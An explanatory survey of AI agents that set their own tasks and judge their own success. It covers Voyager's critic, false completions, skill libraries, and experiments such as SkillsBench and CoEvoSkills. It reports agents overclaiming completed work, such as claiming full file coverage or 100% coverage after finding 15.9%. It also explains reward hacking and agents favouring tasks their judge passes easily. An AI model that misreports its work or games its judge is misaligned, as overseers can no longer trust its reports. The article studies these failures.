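# AI agents that set their own tasks and judge their own success

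## Who sets the task, who does it and who judges it

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from text to write plans, commands and program code. Usually a person gives the agent its task and checks the result. But some agents choose their own next task and judge whether they completed it. Researchers who build these agents hope to create software that keeps learning without a person writing each exercise and marking each answer.

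These systems have three roles: a task proposer that chooses or writes the next task, a solver that attempts it, and a judge that decides whether the attempt succeeded. In a piano examination, different people fill these roles. An examination board picks the piece, the candidate plays it, and an examiner marks it. Someone who learns the piano alone fills all three. They choose a piece, practise it until they conclude that they can play it, and then move on to a harder one. They may be right, but if they can't hear a wrong note, nobody else is there to correct it.

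The judge in an AI system can be a model, a program, a person or a measurement. Judging counts as self-verification when the agent, another copy of its model or another part of the same system does it without an outside record of success. An external check is a test whose result the agent cannot write or alter, such as a program run, a proof checker or a measured outcome. Papers use different names for the judge. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), for example, call it a verifier in *Propose, Solve, Verify*.

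### Why one system takes all three roles

An engineer can write a success test for each task on a fixed list, but nobody can write one in advance for a task that an agent has not yet invented. The agent in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) sets its own tasks in the video game Minecraft, so a second instance of the language model judges whether it has completed them.

Ordinary office work raises a similar difficulty, and *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the examples of reconciling spreadsheets and drafting reports from mixed files. Many different results would be acceptable, so there is no ready-made score, and the agent has to work out the requirements before it can compare its own attempts. Sometimes the agent doesn't know the size of the job either. If it must collect every announcement in a government archive, it cannot tell whether it has finished until it knows how many there are.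 *Forage V2* (2026) describes earlier experiments on such an archive and on a collection of historical publications, in which an agent that had found 15.9% of the items reported 100% coverage because it assumed there were no others.

An agent can choose the steps toward a person's goal, or it can choose the goal itself. AutoGPT, an early agent program, takes a goal from a person and splits it into smaller steps. Similarly, a coding agent told to repair a fault decides which files to read, what to change and when to stop, but the person who asked for the repair can still compare the result with the request. When an agent chooses its own goal, there is no prior request to compare the result with. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent with this freedom and calls evaluating such agents an open challenge. The agent solved its self-chosen tasks well, but it sometimes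 failed to record that it had done one and proposed the same task again on the next run.

The two situations overlap in practice. Voyager's task proposer, for instance, follows a standing instruction from its designers to discover as many diverse things as possible. Both kinds of agent can also stop too soon because they wrongly judge that they have finished.

### A goal is a description plus a test

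Reinforcement learning, the standard method of training by trial and error, gives the clearest account of what it takes to invent a goal. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns situations into actions, so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) assigns a number to each move from state *s*, through action *a*, to new state *s′*, and the agent learns to maximise the sum of these numbers, usually with less weight on later ones. The algorithm has no other information about what the designers wanted, so if the reward function is wrong, training produces the wrong behaviour just as efficiently.

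Engineers normally write both the goals and the reward functions. An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", generates its own goals and learns by pursuing them. In the classical set-up the reward function belongs to the environment, whereas an autotelic agent, as *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) puts the contrast, carries it inside itself. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal accordingly as a pair:

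*g* = (*z*, *R*)

Here *z* is a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence, and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. For example, if a robot must move a block to a target point *z*, *R* can return 1 when the block is less than some tolerance ε from *z*, and 0 otherwise. Changing ε can change the task even though *z* stays the same. The robot has to learn careful placement if ε is one centimetre, but a rough shove is enough if ε is half a metre.

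Inventing a goal therefore means inventing a test for it, but how much work this takes depends on the kind of goal. For block positions, an engineer can write one distance formula that covers every target the agent picks. The agent can then propose goals without having to judge whether it has reached them. Colas and colleagues count this kind of agent as autotelic too, though a simple one. Goals in everyday language, such as tidying a kitchen, have no such formula, so something has to interpret them. Recent systems usually use a language model for this.

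*DAEDALUS* (2026) instructs its task proposer to write each task and its test together. The proposer writes a short request of the kind a person might make, the minimal series of tool calls that would fulfil it, and the conditions on the end state that count as success. It is also told not to require incidental details, such as exact wording or timestamps, that the solver could not have known. The proposer can make a mistake before the solver starts, by writing a test that is stricter than the task and fails good work, or one that is laxer and passes bad work.

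### What the judge can see

Judges differ in the evidence they have. Suppose an agent's task is to speed up the payment page of an online shop so that more customers complete their purchases. The table lists the possible judges in order of how direct their evidence is, starting with the least direct.

| What the judge sees | In the example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | A message that the page is now twice as fast | The agent may not have done the work |
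| The full transcript | Every command the agent ran, with its output | Effects that no command displayed |
| The state of the environment | The files on the server | The new code may be in place and fail to work |
| A program's output | A timing test that loads the page a hundred times | The test covers only the cases its author thought of |
| A measured result in the world | The share of customers who complete a purchase | Results come slowly, and other causes affect them |

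The top two rows differ greatly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files and compared each final message with the transcript. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, even though reading a single line of a file was enough to count. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have covered every file or didn't mention the gap. A judge is unlikely to notice the gap from the final message alone, but can find it by counting the files opened in the transcript.

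*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcript may not capture the decisive evidence, which may be in files, database records or execution results. It distinguishes judges that rule on a fixed packet of text from judges that gather evidence themselves. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. It scored judges by F1, which combines how often a judge's verdicts of success are right with what share of the real successes it finds. Access to the environment raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

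GPT-5-mini improved by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but by less than 2 on one set of database tasks. The judge's ability also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the text alone, higher than GPT-5-mini's score with access.

How far down the table a judge needs to go depends on the task. If success means that a particular file exists, a transcript may be enough. If it means more visitors to a website, the judge needs more than the transcript. Park and Choi (2026) argue in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* that a judge that reads only the transcript can assess the agent's statement that visits rose but cannot find out whether they did. Using a program's output does not by itself make a check external, because an agent that wrote the timing test or can edit it can influence the result.

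Discussions of self-grading often confuse whether the judge is the same model as the solver with how much evidence the judge has. Using a different model does not give the judge more evidence. A copy of the solver with access to the database has much more evidence than a rival company's model that reads only the agent's report. A different model may still be preferable because it may reduce favouritism. Park and Choi cite research by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text.

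### False completions and false rejections

A judge that returns a yes or a no can make two kinds of error. It can accept a task that the solver did not complete (a false completion) or reject one that the solver did complete (a false rejection).

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for both. The agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, looked at the results through cameras, and could end each attempt by claiming success or failure. A hidden program then checked the physical outcome, but the agent never saw the result of that check. In the table, the agent is the judge of its own attempt, and each cell gives the number of attempts for GPT-6 Astra and then for Claude Opus 5, out of 75 each.

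| | Solver completed the task | Solver did not complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | Correct acceptance: 54 and 36 | False completion: 3 and 13 |
| **Judge rejects** | False rejection: 1 and 0 | Correct rejection: 14 and 14 |

The remaining attempts, 3 for Astra and 12 for Opus, ended without a claim because the agent ran out of actions or time. The two models also ran inside different control software, so the comparison is between whole systems. Even so, the errors were mostly failed attempts that the agent accepted as successes. Opus did not reject any of its successes, but 13 of the 49 attempts it accepted had failed. Astra accepted 57 attempts, of which 3 had failed.

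The share of bad work among accepted work depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as on the judge. A judge might wrongly reject one in ten good attempts and wrongly accept one in ten bad ones. If the solver succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, this judge accepts 45 good attempts and 5 bad ones, so a tenth of the accepted work is bad. If the tasks get harder and the solver succeeds in only 10 of 100, the same judge accepts 9 good attempts and 9 bad ones, so half of the accepted work is bad. An agent that keeps moving on to harder tasks will probably run into this problem.

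A judge can wrongly reject a successful run even when it has the right evidence. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to decide whether an agent had moved a set of customer data into a database. The judge counted the rows, inspected individual records and concluded that the evidence of success was clear. But it had also received a false cue that an expert had found the run a failure. It deferred to the expert and ruled against the agent, with a stated confidence of 0.7.

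Some external checks err in only one direction. Wilf and colleagues use a formal verifier, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that a piece of code meets its specification for every permitted input. Such a verifier sometimes fails to confirm correct code, but it never passes code that violates the specification. If the task proposer wrote the wrong requirement into the specification, however, the verifier can still pass code that meets it.

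### What a verdict is used for

A wrong verdict can have lasting effects because many agents keep what appears to have worked, for example in a skill library. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later, such as a program function or a page of written instructions. A skill library is a collection of skills with some way of finding the right one. When a new task comes up, the agent searches the library for relevant skills and builds on them, so a procedure for collecting wood can become one step in a procedure for making tools. The decision to store a skill is called admission, as is the decision to train a model on an attempt. Both decisions normally depend on the judge's verdict, so a false completion that is admitted can affect tasks that the judge never considered.

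Training adds a further danger, reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs, may learn to pass the tests without solving the underlying problem. Park and Choi cite a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a stand-in measure is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true objective. An isolated false completion may be only a chance mistake by the judge, but reinforcement learning can turn the mistake into a habit, because attempts that benefit from it earn reward and become more frequent. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that when the judge is itself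 a language model, the agent may end up optimising for that model's biases instead of the real objective. An agent that also sets its own tasks can also raise its score by favouring the tasks on which its judge is easiest to satisfy.

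## Voyager: a language model decides when a Minecraft task is done

In Minecraft, the player explores a landscape of blocks, collects materials and makes tools from them. The game has no final goal, but better tools let the player mine new materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. An agent can therefore start with easy tasks and keep finding harder ones. Wang and colleagues built Voyager to do this in 2023, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read text but not images.

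Voyager gets a written description of the game instead of a view of the screen. It acts by writing short JavaScript programs, and a software library called Mineflayer turns their commands into movements. GPT-4 does not change as Voyager plays. The agent stores what it learns in its skill library and its lists of completed and failed tasks.

### One cycle

Separate calls to GPT-4 propose tasks, solve them and judge the results. Suppose the agent has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks. The task proposer receives this inventory, a description of the surroundings and the lists of past tasks. It is instructed to choose a new task that is not too hard yet and state it in a short phrase, such as "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe". Wang and colleagues want the agent to begin with basic skills, so at first they give the proposer only a few facts about the agent's situation. They leave out health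 and hunger, for example, until the agent has completed fifteen tasks.

The solver then writes a program for the task. Its prompt includes the five stored skills whose descriptions best match the situation. Voyager runs the program in the game and collects its printed messages and any errors, which often show what went wrong. When one program tried to make an "acacia axe", the software reported that no such item existed, and GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe.

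After each run, the judge, which Wang and colleagues call the critic, receives the task and the agent's new state. If the agent still has its planks and sticks but no pickaxe, the critic should return a failure verdict and advice to make the pickaxe at the crafting table from three planks and two sticks. The solver receives this critique with its old program, the messages and the errors, and tries again.

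If the critic accepts the result, Voyager stores the program in the skill library, adds the task to the completed list and gets a new task from the proposer. If the critic rejects four versions in a row, Voyager adds the task to the failed list and moves on, though the proposer may choose it again later. The critic's verdicts therefore affect which tasks are chosen later as well as which programs are stored.

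### What the critic reads and returns

The critic is GPT-4, prompted "to evaluate if I have met the task requirements", and exceeding them counts as success. The prompt also includes the type of landscape, the time of day, the names of nearby blocks, the agent's health, hunger, position, equipment and inventory, the contents of any chests, the task, and general advice on how to carry it out. Wang and colleagues left out the list of nearby creatures because they thought it wasn't useful for judging completion.

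They also included seven worked examples, five successes and two failures. The table shows five of the seven, and its last column gives a way the same evidence could mislead.

| Task | Evidence in the example | Verdict | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine 3 wood logs | Two oak logs and two spruce logs in the inventory | Success | The agent may have had the logs already |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | Planks and sticks, but no pickaxe | Failure | The agent may have made one and put it in a chest |
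| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | Success | The flesh may come from an earlier zombie |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat nearby | Success | The wheat may belong to a village |
| Eat 1 item of food | A full hunger bar | Success | The bar may have been full before |

Most of these gaps arise because the critic receives the agent's inventory from after the attempt but not from before it, so it can't check what the agent has just gained.

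The critic receives neither the program nor the messages it printed. This prevents one kind of error, because the solver writes those messages and they can be wrong. One stored skill tries to mine ten blocks of cobbled deepslate, a type of stone, and then prints that it has mined ten. But the mining function in the solver's prompt collects only as many blocks as it finds nearby, so the skill could print the same message after collecting four. The critic can count the blocks in the inventory, whereas relying on the message would lead it to accept the unfinished task.

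The critic must answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, with three fields for its reasoning, a true-or-false value for success, and a critique. The reasoning comes first so that GPT-4 works through the evidence before it gives a verdict. The critic cannot answer "cannot tell", and it cannot open a chest or look around for more evidence. If the description doesn't show whether the task succeeded, the critic has to guess.

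### Why the inventory is good evidence

Wang and colleagues designed the other two roles around the evidence available to the critic. They told the task proposer to avoid tasks that require "information beyond the player's status to verify", such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a certain size. The same rule excludes all placing, building, planting and trading. They also told the solver that the completion check uses the final inventory.

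As a result, a typical task and the evidence for it match almost word for word. If the task is "Craft 1 iron pickaxe", the critic checks the inventory for an iron pickaxe. The game keeps that record, and the agent cannot add an item to it without obtaining the item, so the inventory is close to ground truth for tasks about obtaining things. The critic mostly has to interpret names, such as by counting both oak and spruce logs as wood, or recognizing raw iron as the item that comes from mining iron ore. This is still self-verification, because the critic is another copy of the agent's own model.

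A short program could do much of the work of judging whether Minecraft tasks are done. In *StructAgent* (2026), each subgoal consists of a verb, an item and a number, and the agent advances only when an inventory check confirms that it has the item. The same rule works for every such subgoal. The agent succeeded on 76% of its tasks on average, compared with 59% for an earlier agent, Optimus-1, although the two differ in more than the check. A language model is more useful for judging fights and meals, which leave indirect evidence, but its judgments are also less certain on those tasks.

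### What the 73% figure measures

Voyager found an average of 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, each a round of writing and running a program. Its three runs produced 63, 58 and 67 items. The next best system, a version of AutoGPT that Wang and colleagues adapted for Minecraft, found 11, 22 and 25. Both systems used models from 2023. The item counts came from the game, not from the critic's verdicts, so a critic that accepted every task as complete could not have raised the total.

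Wang and colleagues removed or replaced Voyager's parts one at a time to find out what each contributed. When they replaced the task proposer with a random choice among 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained, the number of items the agent obtained fell by 93%. Keeping the critic did not prevent this drop, because the agent could be given a task that needed iron tools before it had made any wooden ones.

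The number fell by 73% when they removed the critic. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents in the physical world, cites this result as evidence that the acceptance test affects what an agent learns to reuse. The test may well have that effect, but the experiment cannot isolate it because removing the critic changed several things at once.

Without a critic, the agent had no signal that a task was complete, so it spent four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked. At that rate, 160 iterations are enough for only 40 tasks. If the full system averaged two rounds per task, it could attempt 80, so the lack of a stopping signal would by itself halve the number of tasks. The solver also lost the critic's advice on what to fix. Wang and colleagues do not specify which programs this version stored or which tasks it listed as completed.

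The 73% drop is the combined effect of all these changes. Voyager did much better with this critic than with none, but the drop doesn't measure how often the critic was right. A critic that made quite a few mistakes could still save many wasted rounds. To measure the critic's accuracy, someone would have to compare its verdicts with what had happened in the game, or replace it with a checker that never errs and see how much Voyager improves. Wang and colleagues report neither comparison and give no error rate for the critic. They did measure the search for relevant skills, which put the right skill among its top five results in 96.5% of 309 samples.

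The comparison systems suggest that the critic is of little use alone. Reflexion had the same critic but no task proposer or skill library, and it found only five items in each run. Its standing task was to explore the world and get as many items as possible, and an inventory can't show whether an agent has done that. The adapted AutoGPT had no critic and treated a subtask as complete if its program ran without an error. It found more items than Reflexion, partly because it split the goal into smaller steps.

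A further test gives indirect evidence of whether the programs that the critic admitted to the skill library worked. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four new tasks, which were to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts and needed 18 to 21 iterations on average, depending on the task. Without it, Voyager succeeded in eleven and needed 26 to 36 on average. Many of the stored programs must have worked for the library to save so many iterations, but the test does not show what share were faulty.

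### Spider string and copper swords

The paper describes one mistake by the critic, which sometimes rejected a success because it did not recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. The critic's prompt explains that rotten flesh means a dead zombie but has no similar example for spiders, so GPT-4 had to infer the connection. A dead spider sometimes drops nothing, which leaves no evidence of the fight in the inventory.

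After a false rejection, the solver goes on rewriting a program that already works. If the critic keeps rejecting the result, Voyager never stores the program, and the task later appears on the task proposer's list of "Failed tasks that are too hard". A false completion would put a faulty program in the library. Wang and colleagues describe no false completions, but some may have occurred, because a wrongly accepted task doesn't lead to repeated attempts that a researcher would notice.

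Voyager's task proposer also suggested impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. The critic correctly rejects every attempt at such a task, but the agent still loses four rounds. The list of failed tasks then wrongly describes the task to the proposer as hard, when it is impossible.

*Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Minecraft agent that limits this waste. Its task proposer is told not to repeat a task that has failed more than three times, so the agent doesn't keep trying to make copper swords forever. But if the critic wrongly rejects a task several times, the agent is told to give up something it can do.

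### Buildings and VoyagerVision

Text is good for checking whether Voyager has made a pickaxe but poor for checking whether it has built a house, because the text names nearby blocks without giving their number or positions. If the names include oak planks, the agent could be beside a finished house, a single wall or a heap of leftover material. Wang and colleagues therefore had people take over as the critic for building tasks. These people looked at the structure and told Voyager what to change. With this feedback, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, an obsidian frame that leads to another part of the game. In another version, people took over as the task proposer and split a building into smaller steps.

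In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) made a model responsible for judging success again. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, and supplied a screenshot from the agent's point of view. They told the critic to rely mainly on the screenshot for building tasks and the solver to move to a good viewpoint after each build. They also removed the ban on building from the task proposer's prompt.

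They then set the agent five structures, with ten attempts at each, and checked the critic's verdicts by hand.

| Structure | Accepted by the critic, out of 10 | Really complete |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 | 7 |
| Wall | 2 | 2 |
| Stairs | 6 | 6 |
| Nether portal | 1 | 1 |
| Pyramid | 4 | 2 |

The critic accepted 20 builds, and 18 of them were complete. The other two were pyramids, which made up half of the pyramids it accepted. Smyth and Suglia report no false rejections, but it is unclear from their description how closely they re-examined the builds the critic rejected.

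Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. The portal was the hardest structure, yet the only portal the critic accepted was real. A working portal fills with a bright purple surface, which is easy to see. The pyramid had to have three centred layers of 36, 16 and 4 blocks, and a picture from one side hides much of it. The screenshot shows the result directly, but the solver decides where to stand when the system takes it. Smyth and Suglia found that it sometimes chose a poor viewpoint, which limited what the critic could assess. The critic accepted only four pyramids, so the error rate is very uncertain.

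Screenshots made little difference in collecting materials. GPT-4o took an average of 19 iterations to get a stone pickaxe both with and without screenshots. For an iron pickaxe, the average was 27 iterations with them and 25 without. Each version had only three runs, but the result fits the idea that the inventory already contained the evidence needed to judge these tasks.

When the agent chose its own building projects, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations. This figure is weaker evidence than Voyager's item count because the game records which items a player has, but not which walls and pyramids the player has finished. Smyth and Suglia describe a manual check for the fixed tests but not for these projects.

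Programs can also check some buildings. The tests in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) activate a construction, for example by pressing a button, and compare the recorded changes in the game with what it was supposed to do. This makes the check external and removes the problem of viewpoint. But people wrote these tests in advance, so they don't cover buildings that an agent invents.

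### Later changes to the critic

Liu and colleagues gave their critic the inventory from before the task and the log of messages from the run, both of which Voyager's critic lacked. The critic could use the log as evidence of failure but never as evidence of success. This is a sensible rule for messages that the agent's own programs print, because a program is unlikely to print that a tool is missing unless something has gone wrong, but it may print a success message whether or not the task succeeded.

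The earlier inventory only partly solves the problem of items that the agent already had. The prompt begins with an instruction for the critic to look at changes in the inventory. But under its later rules, a mining task succeeds if the item is in the current inventory or its count has increased, and a crafting task succeeds if the item is there at all. An agent that starts with an iron pickaxe has therefore already completed the task of making one. Smyth and Suglia dealt with the same confusion by changing the tasks. If the agent has four logs and needs eleven, their task proposer must set a target of eleven logs, not seven more.

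Better inputs don't help much if the model lacks basic knowledge of the game. *MindForge* (2024) tested Voyager with three smaller, open-weight models. These agents collected a single block of dirt in 4% to 27% of attempts, depending on the model, while GPT-4 succeeded every time. One model wrongly assumed that it needed a tool to dig dirt, and the critic's feedback did not help the agent recover from such early mistakes. The solver and critic used the same model, so they probably shared its false beliefs. When two equally weak agents discussed the task, their success rates stayed the same or fell. The paper does not report how often the critic was right.

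Some Minecraft tests judge agents with programs instead of a language model. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) uses simple programs that check for evidence in the game, and it found that GPT-4o failed about 33% of 216 subtasks. If the agent had accepted all its own work, it would have counted those failures as successes. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation test, checks both whether an agent completes a task and whether it knows that it has. A program samples the player's position once a second, and the agent passes only if it reaches every destination in order and declares that it has finished.

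*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) rebuilt Voyager with a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and ran 30 agents for 30 game days each. Only one got beyond iron tools. A simpler agent with the same model, but without a memory or a skill library, reached diamond tools in 16 of 30 cases. The agents played on the hard setting and had no ready-made commands for gathering or smelting, so this was a harder test than the original. The study compares whole agents, so it cannot show whether the critic caused Voyager's poor results.

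Their own system, OpenKAGE, shares skills among a group of agents and counts how often each skill succeeds and fails. Calls to skills written by another agent succeeded 94% of the time. But a call counts as a success if the program returns without an error, so the program that reports ten blocks after mining four would pass. The adapted AutoGPT used the same test to decide that a subtask was complete.

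## Skill libraries filled with self-approved skills

Voyager records a false completion in both its skill library and its list of completed tasks. Suppose the agent already has an iron pickaxe, so the critic accepts a program that makes nothing. Voyager then stores the program as a way to craft iron pickaxes. When a later task needs an iron pickaxe, Voyager finds this program because it searches by description, and a faulty program can still have a matching description. The solver may then call it as the first step in a program for mining diamonds.

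The diamond program works as long as the old pickaxe lasts, so the critic accepts it too. The fault appears only when the agent starts without a pickaxe, for example in a new world, and by then several programs may depend on the faulty one. Meanwhile, crafting an iron pickaxe is on the list of completed tasks, so the task proposer moves on to harder tasks instead of setting that one again.

### The arithmetic of admission

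Call a stored skill invalid if the attempt behind it failed. The share of invalid skills depends on how often the solver succeeds (*p*), how often the judge accepts a success (*a*) and how often it accepts a failure (*b*). If the agent stores one skill for each accepted attempt, then:

share invalid = (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 30% of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 succeed, and the judge accepts 285 of them. The other 700 fail, and the judge accepts 140 of them. The library then holds 425 skills, of which 140 (33%) are invalid.

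A false-acceptance rate of 20% is realistic for some current models. The CodeActionBench counts given earlier give rates of 18% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Opus 5. Reducing false acceptances helps far more than reducing false rejections. If the judge in the example accepted every success, the invalid share would fall only from 33% to 32%, whereas accepting 2% of failures instead of 20% would reduce it to about 5%.

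Building skills out of other skills makes the problem worse. If a new skill calls three stored ones, and each has a 67% chance of being valid, all three are valid only about 30% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67). If the solver writes a sound program half the time when all three work, and always fails otherwise, only 15% of its attempts at larger skills succeed. With the same judge, 54% of the larger skills that enter the library are invalid, compared with 33% of the simpler ones.

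Retries add more false completions because each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Voyager allows four rounds per task. If a task is impossible and the judge wrongly accepts each try 20% of the time, the chance that it accepts at least one of four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Retries can also add false completions on possible tasks. At the rates above, false completions rise from 14 per 100 tasks with one try each to 29 with up to four. The invalid share of the library stays at 33% because the agent also stores more valid skills.

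These calculations assume that errors are independent. In practice, a judge that cannot recognise a certain kind of failure will probably accept it repeatedly. Such correlation improves some of the figures. If three related skills are always either all valid or all invalid, the chance that all three work is 67%, not 30%. If the judge accepts all four tries at one in five impossible tasks and none at the rest, the chance of a false completion stays at 20%. But the errors are then concentrated in certain parts of the library, and rechecking with the same judge won't reveal them.

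The solver also revises its program before each retry in response to the judge's criticism, which may bring the result closer to what the judge accepts without making it correct. If the false-acceptance rate rises from 10% on the first try to 20%, 30% and 40% on the next three, the chance of a false completion across all four is about 70%.

The arithmetic also treats every invalid skill as useless and every stored skill as equally likely to be called. A real agent may notice that a stored program has crashed and work around it, so a library with many invalid skills can still be better than no library. Experiments are needed to measure how much invalid skills help or hurt.

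### What SkillsBench tested

Much of the research on self-written skills starts from a comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *SkillsBench*. They collected professional tasks in areas such as finance, science and office work, each with a fixed test program. In the latest version, with 87 tasks, skills that people had written and reviewed raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. On three of these combinations, they also tested skills that the model had written for itself.

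| System | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills made all three systems worse, by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points. One session of the model read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve the task itself. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills available. The first session had no finished attempt to learn from, no judge decided whether its skills were good enough to keep, and the agent did not carry them over to other tasks. The experiment therefore measured the value of advice that a model writes before trying a task, and did not test a library that grows through experience or the effect of false completions.

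An earlier version of the benchmark used a simpler procedure, in which the agent wrote down relevant knowledge and then solved the task. Across five systems, the average pass rate with this procedure was 1.3 points lower than without skills. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, calls for independent replication of that result and treats the proposed explanations as hypotheses.

Li and colleagues examined a small set of attempts from the later experiment to find out what had gone wrong. In ten of twelve attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills, so their quality could not have mattered. In one Claude Code attempt, the agent produced a correct file, but writing skills used up the session before it had saved its answer in the right place.

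When an agent did use its skills, it could inherit their mistakes. A skill for calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan stated as fact that the measurements were in millimetres, and both agents that received it ran its script without question. Their answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand under the test then in use. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the assumption was less clearly wrong than it first seemed. Another skill, for measuring vital signs by radar, had a plausibility check too loose to catch the skill's own implausible output.

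### CoEvoSkills adds testing

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 85 tasks from the same benchmark and added the testing that the original comparison lacked. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted its own skills, tested them and revised them at least three times before a fresh session used them. This condition, which most closely resembles a library of self-approved skills among these experiments, raised the pass rate by only 3.5 points.

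CoEvoSkills adds two checks. A second session of the same model receives the task, the input files and the output, but not the skill or the reasoning of the session that wrote it. It writes its own tests, and when one fails, it explains the failure and suggests a repair. When all these tests pass, the system runs the skill in a fresh environment against the benchmark's hidden tests, which return only pass or fail. The system can use the hidden tests up to five times per task.

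| Condition | Check on the skills before use | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | None | 30.6% |
| Skills written in one go | None | 32.0% |
| Skills tested by their writer | The same session's own tests | 34.1% |
| Human-written skills | Review by people | 53.5% |
| Full CoEvoSkills | A second session's tests, then the hidden tests | 71.1% |
| CoEvoSkills without the second session | The hidden tests only | 41.1% |
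| Background documents but no skills | None | 42.4% |

In the survey of skill libraries cited earlier, Li presents the drop from 71.1% to 41.1% as evidence that admission tests matter. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because both versions kept the external check. The weaker version lost the explanations of what to repair, much as Voyager lost its critic's advice in the test by Wang and colleagues. The weaker version did no better than an agent that had only read the background documents. This suggests that a bare pass or fail is a poor guide to fixing a complicated skill, although each reduced version was run only once.

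CoEvoSkills received up to five pass-or-fail results from each task's hidden tests, and its 71.1% score came from the same tasks. The human-written skills had no such feedback from these runs, so the comparison does not establish that agents write better skills than people. The score also can't be compared directly with the newer SkillsBench figures. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the set of tasks changed between versions, as did the instructions and environments of some tasks that stayed.

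In one task, the agent had to find a planet's orbital period to five decimal places from measurements of a star's brightness. Its skill passed all 15 of the second session's tests, which allowed an error of 1%, but failed one of the four hidden tests. Without the hidden tests, the system would have accepted an answer that was not precise enough. Later, the second session rejected the agent's more accurate period of 3.24156 days because its own cruder method gave 3.24158, and it could not tell which of them had made the error.

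### Libraries built from practice on websites

Agents have also built useful libraries with a model as the judge, provided the system runs the skills before the agent relies on them. In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that explores a website, proposes short tasks for itself and practises them. A language model judges each attempt from the actions, the screenshots and the changes on the site. If it accepts the attempt, the agent turns the actions into a Python function. The system then runs the function, using test inputs from the model if any are needed, and repairs it if the run shows a problem.

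One function looks up pills by their markings on a medical website. During testing, its search step failed because the page had several matching buttons, so the agent rewrote the step to select the right one. It recorded the failure and the repair in the function's description for later agents to read. This kind of test is good at finding programs that crash, but it is less reliable when a function runs without errors and does the wrong thing, because a model still has to interpret the outcome.

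The agent spent 160 rounds exploring each site with GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues then measured its success on WebArena, a set of 812 automatically scored tasks on simulated websites. The library raised its success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, where people checked the results, the rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. The functions GPT-4o had written also raised the WebArena success rate of a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 9.2% to 14.1%. These scores did not depend on the model's own verdicts, so the gains are evidence that the libraries contained useful skills.

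SkillWeaver's main experiments compare only the finished library with no library, so they don't show how much of the gain came from testing. Li reports that when SkillWeaver skipped practice and verification, it did worse on its hardest web tasks than an agent with no library, but gives no figures. Skipping practice also deprives the agent of the successful attempts from which it writes its functions, so even a large drop would not measure the judge's contribution alone.

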